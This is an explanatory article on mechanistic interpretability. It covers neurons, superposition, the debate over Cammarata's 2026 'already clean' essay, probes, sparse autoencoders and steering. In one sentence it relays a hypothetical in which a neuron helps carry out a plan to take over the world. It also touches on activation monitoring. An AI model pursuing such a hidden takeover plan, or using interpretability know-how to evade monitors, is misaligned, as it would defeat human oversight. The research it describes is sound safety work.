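# Reverse-engineering trained neural networks, and instrumenting them for testing

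## What a trained network contains, and what it means to reverse-engineer it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. An automatic procedure called training produces these numbers, and they are not labelled, so a person who opens a finished network's file cannot tell what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how the numbers in a particular network produce its behaviour. Its practitioners call this reverse engineering, as if they were studying a machine or a piece of software whose plans are missing. The field's methods also interest people who test military and other mission software and want a record of what happens inside a system as well as of its output.

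A researcher studying part of a network may claim that the part matters, that a description of what it does is correct in the laboratory, or that the description is dependable enough for a tester to act on. Each claim needs its own evidence, though it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

### Weights, activations and layers

A network computes in layers. It starts from a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output, such as a score for each possible label. The numbers in the lists between input and output are called activations, and they change with the input. The weights (also called parameters) stay the same for every input. Each weight sets how strongly one number influences another.

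Most layers consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function *f*:

activation = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, many layers could compute no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. ReLU also lets a neuron stay at zero until a particular combination of conditions holds.

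Training begins with random weights. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It then shifts all the weights a little in the helpful direction and repeats the process with more examples, many times. Nobody decides that a particular neuron should represent wheels. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers need only design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Knowing what task a network performs doesn't reveal how it performs it, either. The review cites an image model that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, because fingers so often appeared with fish in its training photographs.

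### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network with a few parts of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard description of transformers for interpretability work.

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step replaces each token with a list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no computing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

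Two kinds of layer alternate along it. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For the token at position *i*, a head computes

outputᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*. The numbers Aᵢⱼ say how much the head takes from each position, and the two matrices of weights, W_V and W_O, determine what it takes and in what form it delivers it. (The Aᵢⱼ often go by the name of "attention weights", but the network computes them afresh for every text, so they are activations.) The other kind is the MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, which consists of neurons of the sort described above and works on one position at a time. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the stream into a score for every token that might come next.

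GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 such layers. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons before that point outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. All the information those neurons pass on must fit through the stream, and this crowding is one reason its contents are hard to read.

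### What a weight means

Someone with a network on their own computer can easily see every activation and weight, but it is hard to determine what the values represent, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights*. There are several different things one may want to know about what they represent, and InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has an example of each.

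Someone reverse-engineering a network may want to know what an activation stands for. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron whose activation rises when part of a car is in view. They may also want to know what a weight does between two quantities they already understand. The weights leading into the car neuron cause windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part to raise its activation. Or they may want to know what algorithm a whole group of neurons carries out. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how InceptionV1 recognises dogs' heads. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, each of which suppresses the other. It then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The network could instead have used a cruder method, such as detecting any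 jumble of eyes, fur and snout. One has to look at the connections to find out which method it uses, because a list of what each neuron responds to would not settle the question.

The meaning of a weight depends on the meaning of the activations at its two ends. Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, "wheels" and "windows", each 1 if the thing is present and 0 if not. If both weights are 1 and the bias is −1.5, the total exceeds zero, and the neuron fires, only when both are present. If the layer below instead encoded the same information in the sum and the difference of the two inputs, the neuron would need a weight of 1 on the sum and 0 on the difference to compute the same function.

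| Wheels | Windows | Sum | Difference | Total with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron's weights have changed from (1, 1) to (1, 0), but its behaviour is the same. Someone who mistook the second input for "windows" would wrongly conclude from the zero that windows are irrelevant. The opposite error is also possible. A neuron that depends on wheels alone has weights (1, 0) on the original inputs but (0.5, 0.5) on the sum and difference, so it appears to combine two things.

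Apart from a change of scale and the sign of one axis, taking the sum and difference rotates the two original axes by 45 degrees. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate a transformer's whole residual stream in this way, adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it, without altering the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to be more meaningful than any other direction. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's total separately. A ReLU that received the difference, for example, would turn −1 into 0 and lose part of the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) argues that applying the function separately often encourages meaningful quantities to line up with individual neurons, much as a processor that works on bytes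 encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte.

Sometimes one can avoid the problem by considering only quantities whose meaning is already clear. The simplest case in Elhage and colleagues' paper is a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Multiplying the two matrices gives a single table with tokens on both axes, so every entry has a clear meaning. At best, the table approximates how often each token follows each other token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". When there are neurons in between, this approach usually doesn't work, and one has to interpret the activations first.

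### Checking by interference

Ablation is the field's basic experiment. The experimenter removes or neutralises part of the network, runs the network again and checks how the output changes. In the car example, the activation is 0.5 when wheels and windows are present. Forcing the wheels input to 0 reduces the activation to 0, so the activation depends on wheels.

Forcing the windows input to 0 has the same effect. Each ablation removes the entire activation, so the two losses can't be treated as each input's share of it. With a bias of −0.5 instead of −1.5, either input alone would make the neuron fire. An experimenter who removed one input at a time and recorded only whether the neuron fired would then conclude that neither input made any difference. The experimenter also has to choose the replacement value carefully. Zero means "no wheels" here, but it has no such natural meaning for many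 activations, so experimenters often use an average value or one taken from a run on a different network input. The result also depends on how the experimenter has divided up the network. In the sum-and-difference version, one input accounts for the whole activation and the other for none of it.

Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Olah and colleagues propose a stricter test: someone who understands a small piece of a network should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

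### The comparison with compiled programs

Elhage and colleagues introduce their work on transformers by comparing it to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Programmers write source code with named variables and some visible structure, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that retain little of either. Reverse engineers work back from those instructions. Olah develops the comparison furthest. In his version, the weights correspond to the compiled program, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or a direction to a variable.

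The comparison with programs gives a reason to think the task is possible. Nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs, since even an image of 100 black or white pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10³⁰. A large program accepts as many inputs, but people can still understand it because its code is a finite description of what happens to every one of them. A network's weights are also a finite description, though the largest language models already had hundreds of billions of them when Olah was writing. He therefore expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. He sees the central task as dividing the activations into variables that people can understand separately, since nobody can interpret a line such as *y = x + 5* without knowing what *x* and *y* are.

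A trained network differs from a compiled program first in that it never had source code. A compiler discards information that once existed. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on decompilers (tools that reconstruct source code from compiled programs), lists variables, types and names among the losses and says that conventional tools can recover at least part of them. Researchers who train neural networks to decompile programs compile known source code and use the pairs as training data, so they can compare the output with the original. They can also check how the reconstructed program behaves. *Faultless* (2026) validates neural decompilers this way, by testing whether programs are equivalent. Researchers can check an account of a trained network's internals only against the network's behaviour, and two quite different accounts may pass that check equally well.

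This worry arises in practice with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations in terms of a large learned dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on them and notes that the features they yield are not the only possible way to break the activations down. Someone reverse-engineering software may also struggle to divide memory into variables, but in that case the programmer had already chosen a division.

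Networks are also less tidy than programs. Voss and colleagues usually examine only the largest weights leading into a neuron, and they admit that they do not know how much of the explanation lies in the long tail of small ones. But networks are easier to study than brains in one respect. Voss and colleagues note that a neuroscientist with a complete map of which cells connect to which would still lack the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits. Someone studying an artificial network has all of this information from the start.

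### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* (2020), written at OpenAI, set out the programme that most later work took up or reacted against. Saliency maps and other input-based explanations estimate which pixels or words in a particular input most affected the network's answer. *Zoom In* instead looks for the mechanism in the weights that handles a whole class of inputs, including those that nobody has tried yet.

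Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks and called them speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a network and correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case. The second is that features connected by weights form circuits, which can be studied as rigorously as the features themselves. The circuits they studied often had fewer than a dozen features. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They modeled the format on Theodor Schwann's three claims about living cells from 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

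Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was that several image classifiers of different design contained detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. If the claim proved false, the research could continue, but researchers would have to start afresh with each network and would do best to concentrate on the few that matter most to society. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, notes that circuits are not the only way to explain a network. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, as machines that move between a finite number of states.

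The claim about features has needed the most revision, starting with the definition of "feature". Defining a feature as any function of the input, as some researchers do, is too broad, because the sum and the difference of wheels and windows then count as features just as much as wheels do. Olah wants a definition that would include a car detector and exclude a detector for "car or cat". The usual definition, a property of the input that people can put into words and that the network represents as a direction, does this, but it leaves out anything people have no words for. He leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a representation divides, and concedes that this is fuzzy. The claim that features are directions has held up only in a weaker form. Sharkey and colleagues report good support for the view that networks represent some concepts as directions, while the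 stronger view, that they represent all concepts this way, is false for some models. Individual neurons were a problem from the start, and *Zoom In* itself describes one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

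## What individual neurons respond to

The label "car detector" is a guess about what makes a neuron fire. To test it, researchers collect the inputs that excite the neuron most, construct images that excite it, and examine its incoming weights. InceptionV1 is one of the networks they have studied most closely in this way. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and car fronts. For six years, it was the standard example of a neuron without a single meaning, but researchers now disagree about whether it has one.

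### Photographs, optimised images and weights

The simplest way to find what a neuron responds to is to run the network on a large collection of photographs, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the ones that activate it most. But if every top photograph shows a car on a road, the neuron might be responding to the car, the road or the grey they have in common. The top few photographs also leave out everything that activates the neuron only moderately.

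Feature visualisation helps to separate the cause from whatever accompanies it. The procedure starts from an image *x* of random noise and calculates, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise the neuron's activation *a*(*x*). It then changes every pixel slightly in the helpful direction and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, but there the weights change, whereas here they stay fixed and the image changes. Left to itself, the procedure tends to end in fine speckle that excites the neuron strongly and looks like nothing in particular. Researchers discourage this by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image a little between steps, so that only sturdier patterns survive. They can also make several images at once and reward differences between them, which helps to expose a neuron that responds to more than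 one thing. The pictures still take practice to read. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, tells readers to look for the shape of the curve and not be put off by the vivid colours on either side of it.

Reading a neuron's weights shows how it fires, and the explanation doesn't depend on which photographs the researcher collected. This method only works if someone already understands the neurons in the layer below, which is one reason to start near the input. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes how these layers turn raw pixels into detectors for curves, circles and triangles, and then for eyes and, crudely, very small heads.

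### Curves and cars

The evidence is strongest for the curve detectors. Each responds to a curve in one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues found curves both in the optimised images and in the photographs that excited these neurons. Artificial drawings of curves excited them too, so the neurons can't have been responding to some object that tends to have curved edges. Rotating a photograph that excited one curve neuron gradually lowered that neuron's activation, and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire.

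Curve-detecting neurons could still have a second function that produces only weak activations. To check, *Curve Detectors* classified photographs across the whole range of activation strengths. The weak activations came from things like edges and angles, which an imperfect curve detector would be expected to pick up, so any unrelated function would have to be rare.

*Curve Circuits* then worked out how the network builds these neurons from line and edge neurons. Roughly, a line raises a curve neuron's activation where it runs along the curve and lowers the activation where it crosses the curve. The researchers used this account to set the weights of a blank network by hand, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. This is about as strong as evidence for a description gets in this field, since a wrong account would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

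The case for the car detector relies more on its weights, which raise its activation when windows appear above wheels and lower it when either part is in the wrong place. Olah and colleagues found that this neuron, which detects only cars, connects strongly to several neurons in the next layer that otherwise seemed to detect dogs. The network thus spreads the information about cars over neurons that also detect other things, rather than passing it to another dedicated car detector.

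### The neuron for cats and cars

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Images optimised to activate it contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* repeats this conclusion, saying that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it."

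Neurons that respond to several different things make circuits hard to read. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron with five meanings that connects to another with five meanings. The single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which researchers can't consider individually.

They favoured superposition as the explanation. This is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Suppose a layer has ten neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, the layer can represent ten features. If each feature instead activates a pair of neurons, the layer can represent 45, one for each possible pair. Each neuron then responds to nine features, which may have nothing in common. A later layer can still identify a feature by checking which two neurons are active, provided that few features occur at the same time.

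Elhage and others studied the trade-off in a toy model in 2022. The input *x* is a list of *n* features, each usually zero. A matrix *W* compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and the same matrix turned on its side tries to recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts *W* and the biases *b* to bring x′ as close to *x* as possible. The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The compressed value is then x₁ − x₂, so the first feature raises it and the second lowers it.

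| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Compressed value | Before ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The model reconstructs each feature correctly when it occurs alone, because the ReLU removes the unwanted −1. When both occur with equal strength, they cancel, and the output is the same as if neither had occurred. If their strengths differ, say 1 and 0.4, the model reconstructs the stronger as 0.6 and the weaker as 0.

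Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features coincide. If each independently occurs 1% of the time, both occur in 1 of every 10,000 inputs (0.01 × 0.01). The alternative, W = (1, 0), dedicates the dimension to the first feature and loses the second whenever it occurs, in 100 of every 10,000 inputs. If each feature occurs with probability *p*, the average squared error is 2p² for sharing and *p* for the dedicated dimension. Sharing therefore has one-fiftieth of the error when *p* is 1%, but the same error when *p* is 50%.

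### What the evidence for superposition covered

The toy model shows that a network could benefit from superposition. It does not show that InceptionV1 or a language model mixes features for this reason, and neither does the presence of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Two neurons have room for two features without overlap, but both neurons will still be polysemantic if the features lie along the neurons' sum and difference, as in the wheels-and-windows example.

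Superposition doesn't have to involve neurons either. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT looked for it in the output layers of openly available language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, they found that the models represented every token, that the tokens' directions overlapped, and that the overlaps shrank in proportion to the model's width, as their theory predicted. This is good evidence for superposition in the output layer. A model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions can't give each token a direction at right angles to all the others, even if each of its neurons responds to only one thing.

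*Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 neurons from a language model that allows only a few of the layer's neurons to be active at once. The smaller layer reproduced the larger one's outputs with a normalised squared error of 0.078. A wide, sparse layer learned from real text can therefore be compressed into an eighth as many neurons with modest loss, as superposition requires. This doesn't show that ordinary training does the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model, relative to other explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

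### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata rejected the superposition account of InceptionV1. He had co-written *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an AI startup that does interpretability research. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and argues that researchers, including himself, misread the examples that had persuaded them of superposition.

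He interprets 4e:55 as detecting a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. This can be tested with things that are neither cats nor cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's. These cases are better evidence than the resemblance between cats and cars, because if the neuron had combined the two by accident, there would be no reason to expect it to respond to a bullet train. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the property underlying both. The revision matters because a V shape alone does not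 explain the whiskers that really did appear in the old optimised images.

He blames much of the remaining confusion on the network's design and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had looked interpretable. He reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. A shortage of neurons therefore seems unlikely to have caused the mixing, since the improved network is the same size.

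Cammarata explains most of the other apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains others, each related to the last. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find them unrelated. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another case from the essay, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr" in them.

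Researchers who believed that networks mix their features together used auxiliary models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate them first. If Cammarata is right, researchers can skip this step and study the neurons directly.

### What counts as one main meaning

The essay's percentages attracted the most attention. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata had managed to interpret 1.7% in 2023 and now, using modern AI tools, estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, he classifies about 90% of neurons as having "one main job", about 7% as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

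In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a short description of each neuron and score it against the neuron's behaviour. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the description accounted for more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, OpenAI counted a little over 1,000 neurons.

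The newer figures depend on a judgement about whether a neuron's uses belong together. A neuron counts as having one main job even if it also has small, related offshoots. That category is reasonable if recursive generalisation is true, but someone has to decide which offshoots are small and related. Head Topics notes that the results depend on thresholds. The press reports give the percentages but not the rule behind them, and they include no scoring against activity comparable to that of 2023. With 500 neurons, chance alone would shift the 70% figure by about four percentage points either way. A stricter or looser definition of "related" could shift it much further.

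Another difference is that the Qwen3 figure counts the "poles" of neurons, not whole neurons. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums together, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. The positive and negative ends are its two poles. If a neuron means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative, it counts as two poles with one main meaning each, though the older definition would class it as polysemantic. Thezvi considers the work a solid contribution but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

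### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he does not think the work significantly changes the field's overall picture. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports a harsher view from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who thinks the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. The worry about hunches is understandable, because an ingenious person can find a common thread in almost any collection of things. Cammarata's own account is open to this objection, since he holds that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a way of saying that the observer has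 not yet found a good explanation. Unless some result would make him stop looking for one, no neuron could be evidence against his view.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. The Hindustan Times reports his concern that even if researchers can make sense of part of what a neuron does, it may be hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone reading the two labels would have no warning of this. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a computation may involve many more than two neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. This is compatible with Cammarata's percentages, because a list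 of what each neuron responds to can be nearly complete while the computation remains largely unexplained. Cammarata expects this gap to close as the work proceeds. He compares the work to a jigsaw, in which each piece one understands limits what its neighbours can be, and he suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about.

Two follow-ups appeared in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, wrote the technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They claim that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They identify the sets of upstream components that make a neuron fire and group these into "modes", which is more explicit than relying on an impression that the neuron's uses belong together. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.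 They also test descriptions in several ways, such as checking whether one can use them to write text that makes the neuron fire, and they compare neurons with random directions. This comparison is relevant to the worry about hunches, because we could learn nothing about neurons from a method that found equally neat meanings in random directions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), from a separate group at Anthropic, study what neurons do when they fire. They start from the fact that a neuron adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream each time, scaled by its activation, so very different inputs can have the same effect. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John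 the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatically written description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence from outside Goodfire that neurons are less tangled than their inputs suggest. It does not replicate the 70% or the 90%, because it concerns a neuron's output and counts only concepts that occur together. They also traced how the model recalls facts by switching neurons off. The neurons that mattered generally stood for concepts related to the fact, but the model usually got the fact wrong only after many of them were changed, so a tester could not have predicted its answer from a correct description of any one of them.

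## Finding concepts in patterns of activity

Even if most neurons have one main meaning, a concept may not have a neuron of its own. The network may represent "this text is in French" as a pattern across hundreds of neurons, or as a direction in the residual stream, where single coordinates mean no more than any other direction. A researcher who can name the concept and collect labelled examples of it can look for the pattern with a probe. One who doesn't know what to look for can train a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, and name the patterns it finds afterwards.

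### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one chosen property from a network's activations. The most common kind takes a weighted sum and passes it through a logistic function, σ:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The *x*s are the activations at one place in the network, the *w*s and *b* are the probe's parameters, and *p* is the probability that the property is present. The logistic function turns a total of 0 into 0.5, a total of 3 into about 0.95 and a total of −3 into about 0.05. The *w*s define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations extend along it.

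In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. They ran Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, on each labelled text and saved one layer's activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. Training adjusted the *w*s and *b* so that *p* was close to 1 for texts labelled "yes" and close to 0 for the others, while the language model's weights stayed fixed. A penalty on large *w*s discouraged the probe from memorising its examples. They scored each probe on texts not used in training. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the probe gives a higher *p* to a random "yes" text than to a random "no" text, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

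How well a probe works depends on which tokens' activations it uses. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that averaging activations over all the tokens in a passage gave much worse probes than using only the last token.

A probe's high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one neuron is 1 for French text and 0 for any other, but every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe could read the language perfectly from this neuron, but ablating the neuron would not change the output. Real networks are less extreme than this, but a layer's activations carry a great deal of information about the text, and a probe with thousands of weights can pick out properties that later layers ignore. To find out whether the network uses a direction, one has to change the activations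 along it and watch the output.

The probe may also have learned the wrong property. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, trained a probe to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text. In their dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. When they ran the probe over millions of other tokens, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A test set from the same source would not have exposed this, because its texts would differ in the same way.

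### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder has to do so by way of a list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a strength *fᵢ* for each item in a dictionary, and its decoder adds up the items' directions *dᵢ* in those strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

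The *eᵢ*, *bᵢ*, *dᵢ* and *c* are all learned, and *F*, the number of items, is usually many times the number of activations. Training tries to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

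For a small example, take a layer of three neurons with activations (3, 7, 4), and a dictionary in which one item stands for French text and another for text about law. The French item has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the law item (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

(3, 7, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8)

so the text is in French and about law, each with a strength of 5. The second neuron owes 4 of its 7 to French and 3 to law, and nobody could have told this from that neuron alone. The encoder can recover both strengths by looking at the other two neurons, because 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 and 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

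The table compares this description with some others, taking λ as 1 and *c* as zero.

| Items used | Strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each neuron | 3, 7, 4 | (3, 7, 4) | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| French only | 6.9 | (4.14, 5.52, 0) | 19.49 | 6.9 | 26.39 |
| French and law | 5, 5 | (3, 7, 4) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| French and law, weakened | 4.7, 4.7 | (2.82, 6.58, 3.76) | 0.27 | 9.4 | 9.67 |

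Because of the penalty, two shared items give a lower loss than three separate neurons. The error term keeps the autoencoder from dropping law. But the last row has the lowest loss, even though its reconstruction is slightly wrong. The penalty therefore reduces accuracy, most of all for weak signals. If French occurred alone with a strength of 0.4, the loss would be lowest with the French item at zero, so French would not appear in the dictionary's output. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but loses more information.

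To train an autoencoder, researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and store the activations from one place in the model. They then train the encoder and decoder on batches of these activations, starting from random weights and adjusting them to reduce the loss. Some items stop responding to anything during training. One remedy is to reset these "dead" items so that they match activations the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Training uses neither labels for concepts such as French or law nor the language model's output. Researchers name an item only after training, by looking at the texts that activate it.

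Papers on the subject generally call the items "features". "Item" is the safer word because an item may not match a feature that the network itself relies on.

Later variants limit the number of active items more directly. TopK autoencoders keep only the *k* strongest items for each set of activations. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated token can have more active items than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each item and sets anything below it to zero. Matryoshka autoencoders train a small dictionary inside a larger one, so the first items must give a rough reconstruction on their own.

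### From 512 neurons to 34 million items

The method became prominent through work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items, and most closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 items.

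One item responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the item was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the item off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is important evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on activations and might merely have picked up patterns in the text. It had no access to the model's predictions, so a sensible effect on them must come from the model.

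Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic item because it was an easy case. To assess typical items, one of them scored a sample of items and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median item scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. If Cammarata is right that the tools of the time were too weak for neurons, that partly explains the neurons' low score.

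A one-layer model is tiny, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 items were active per token. About 65% of the largest dictionary was dead, leaving roughly 12 million working items.

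Some of the items were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, though the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. A third responded to a function that added two numbers, and to another function that only called the first.

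Most of these items did not closely match any single neuron. Of the items that Templeton and colleagues sampled, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

### Steering as a causal check

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αd

In the example above, raising law from 5 to 10 adds 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) and turns (3, 7, 4) into (3, 10, 8). The later layers then compute with the altered activations. Researchers can also "clamp" an item by choosing α so that the item has the same strength at every token. The technique works with any direction, including one from a probe.

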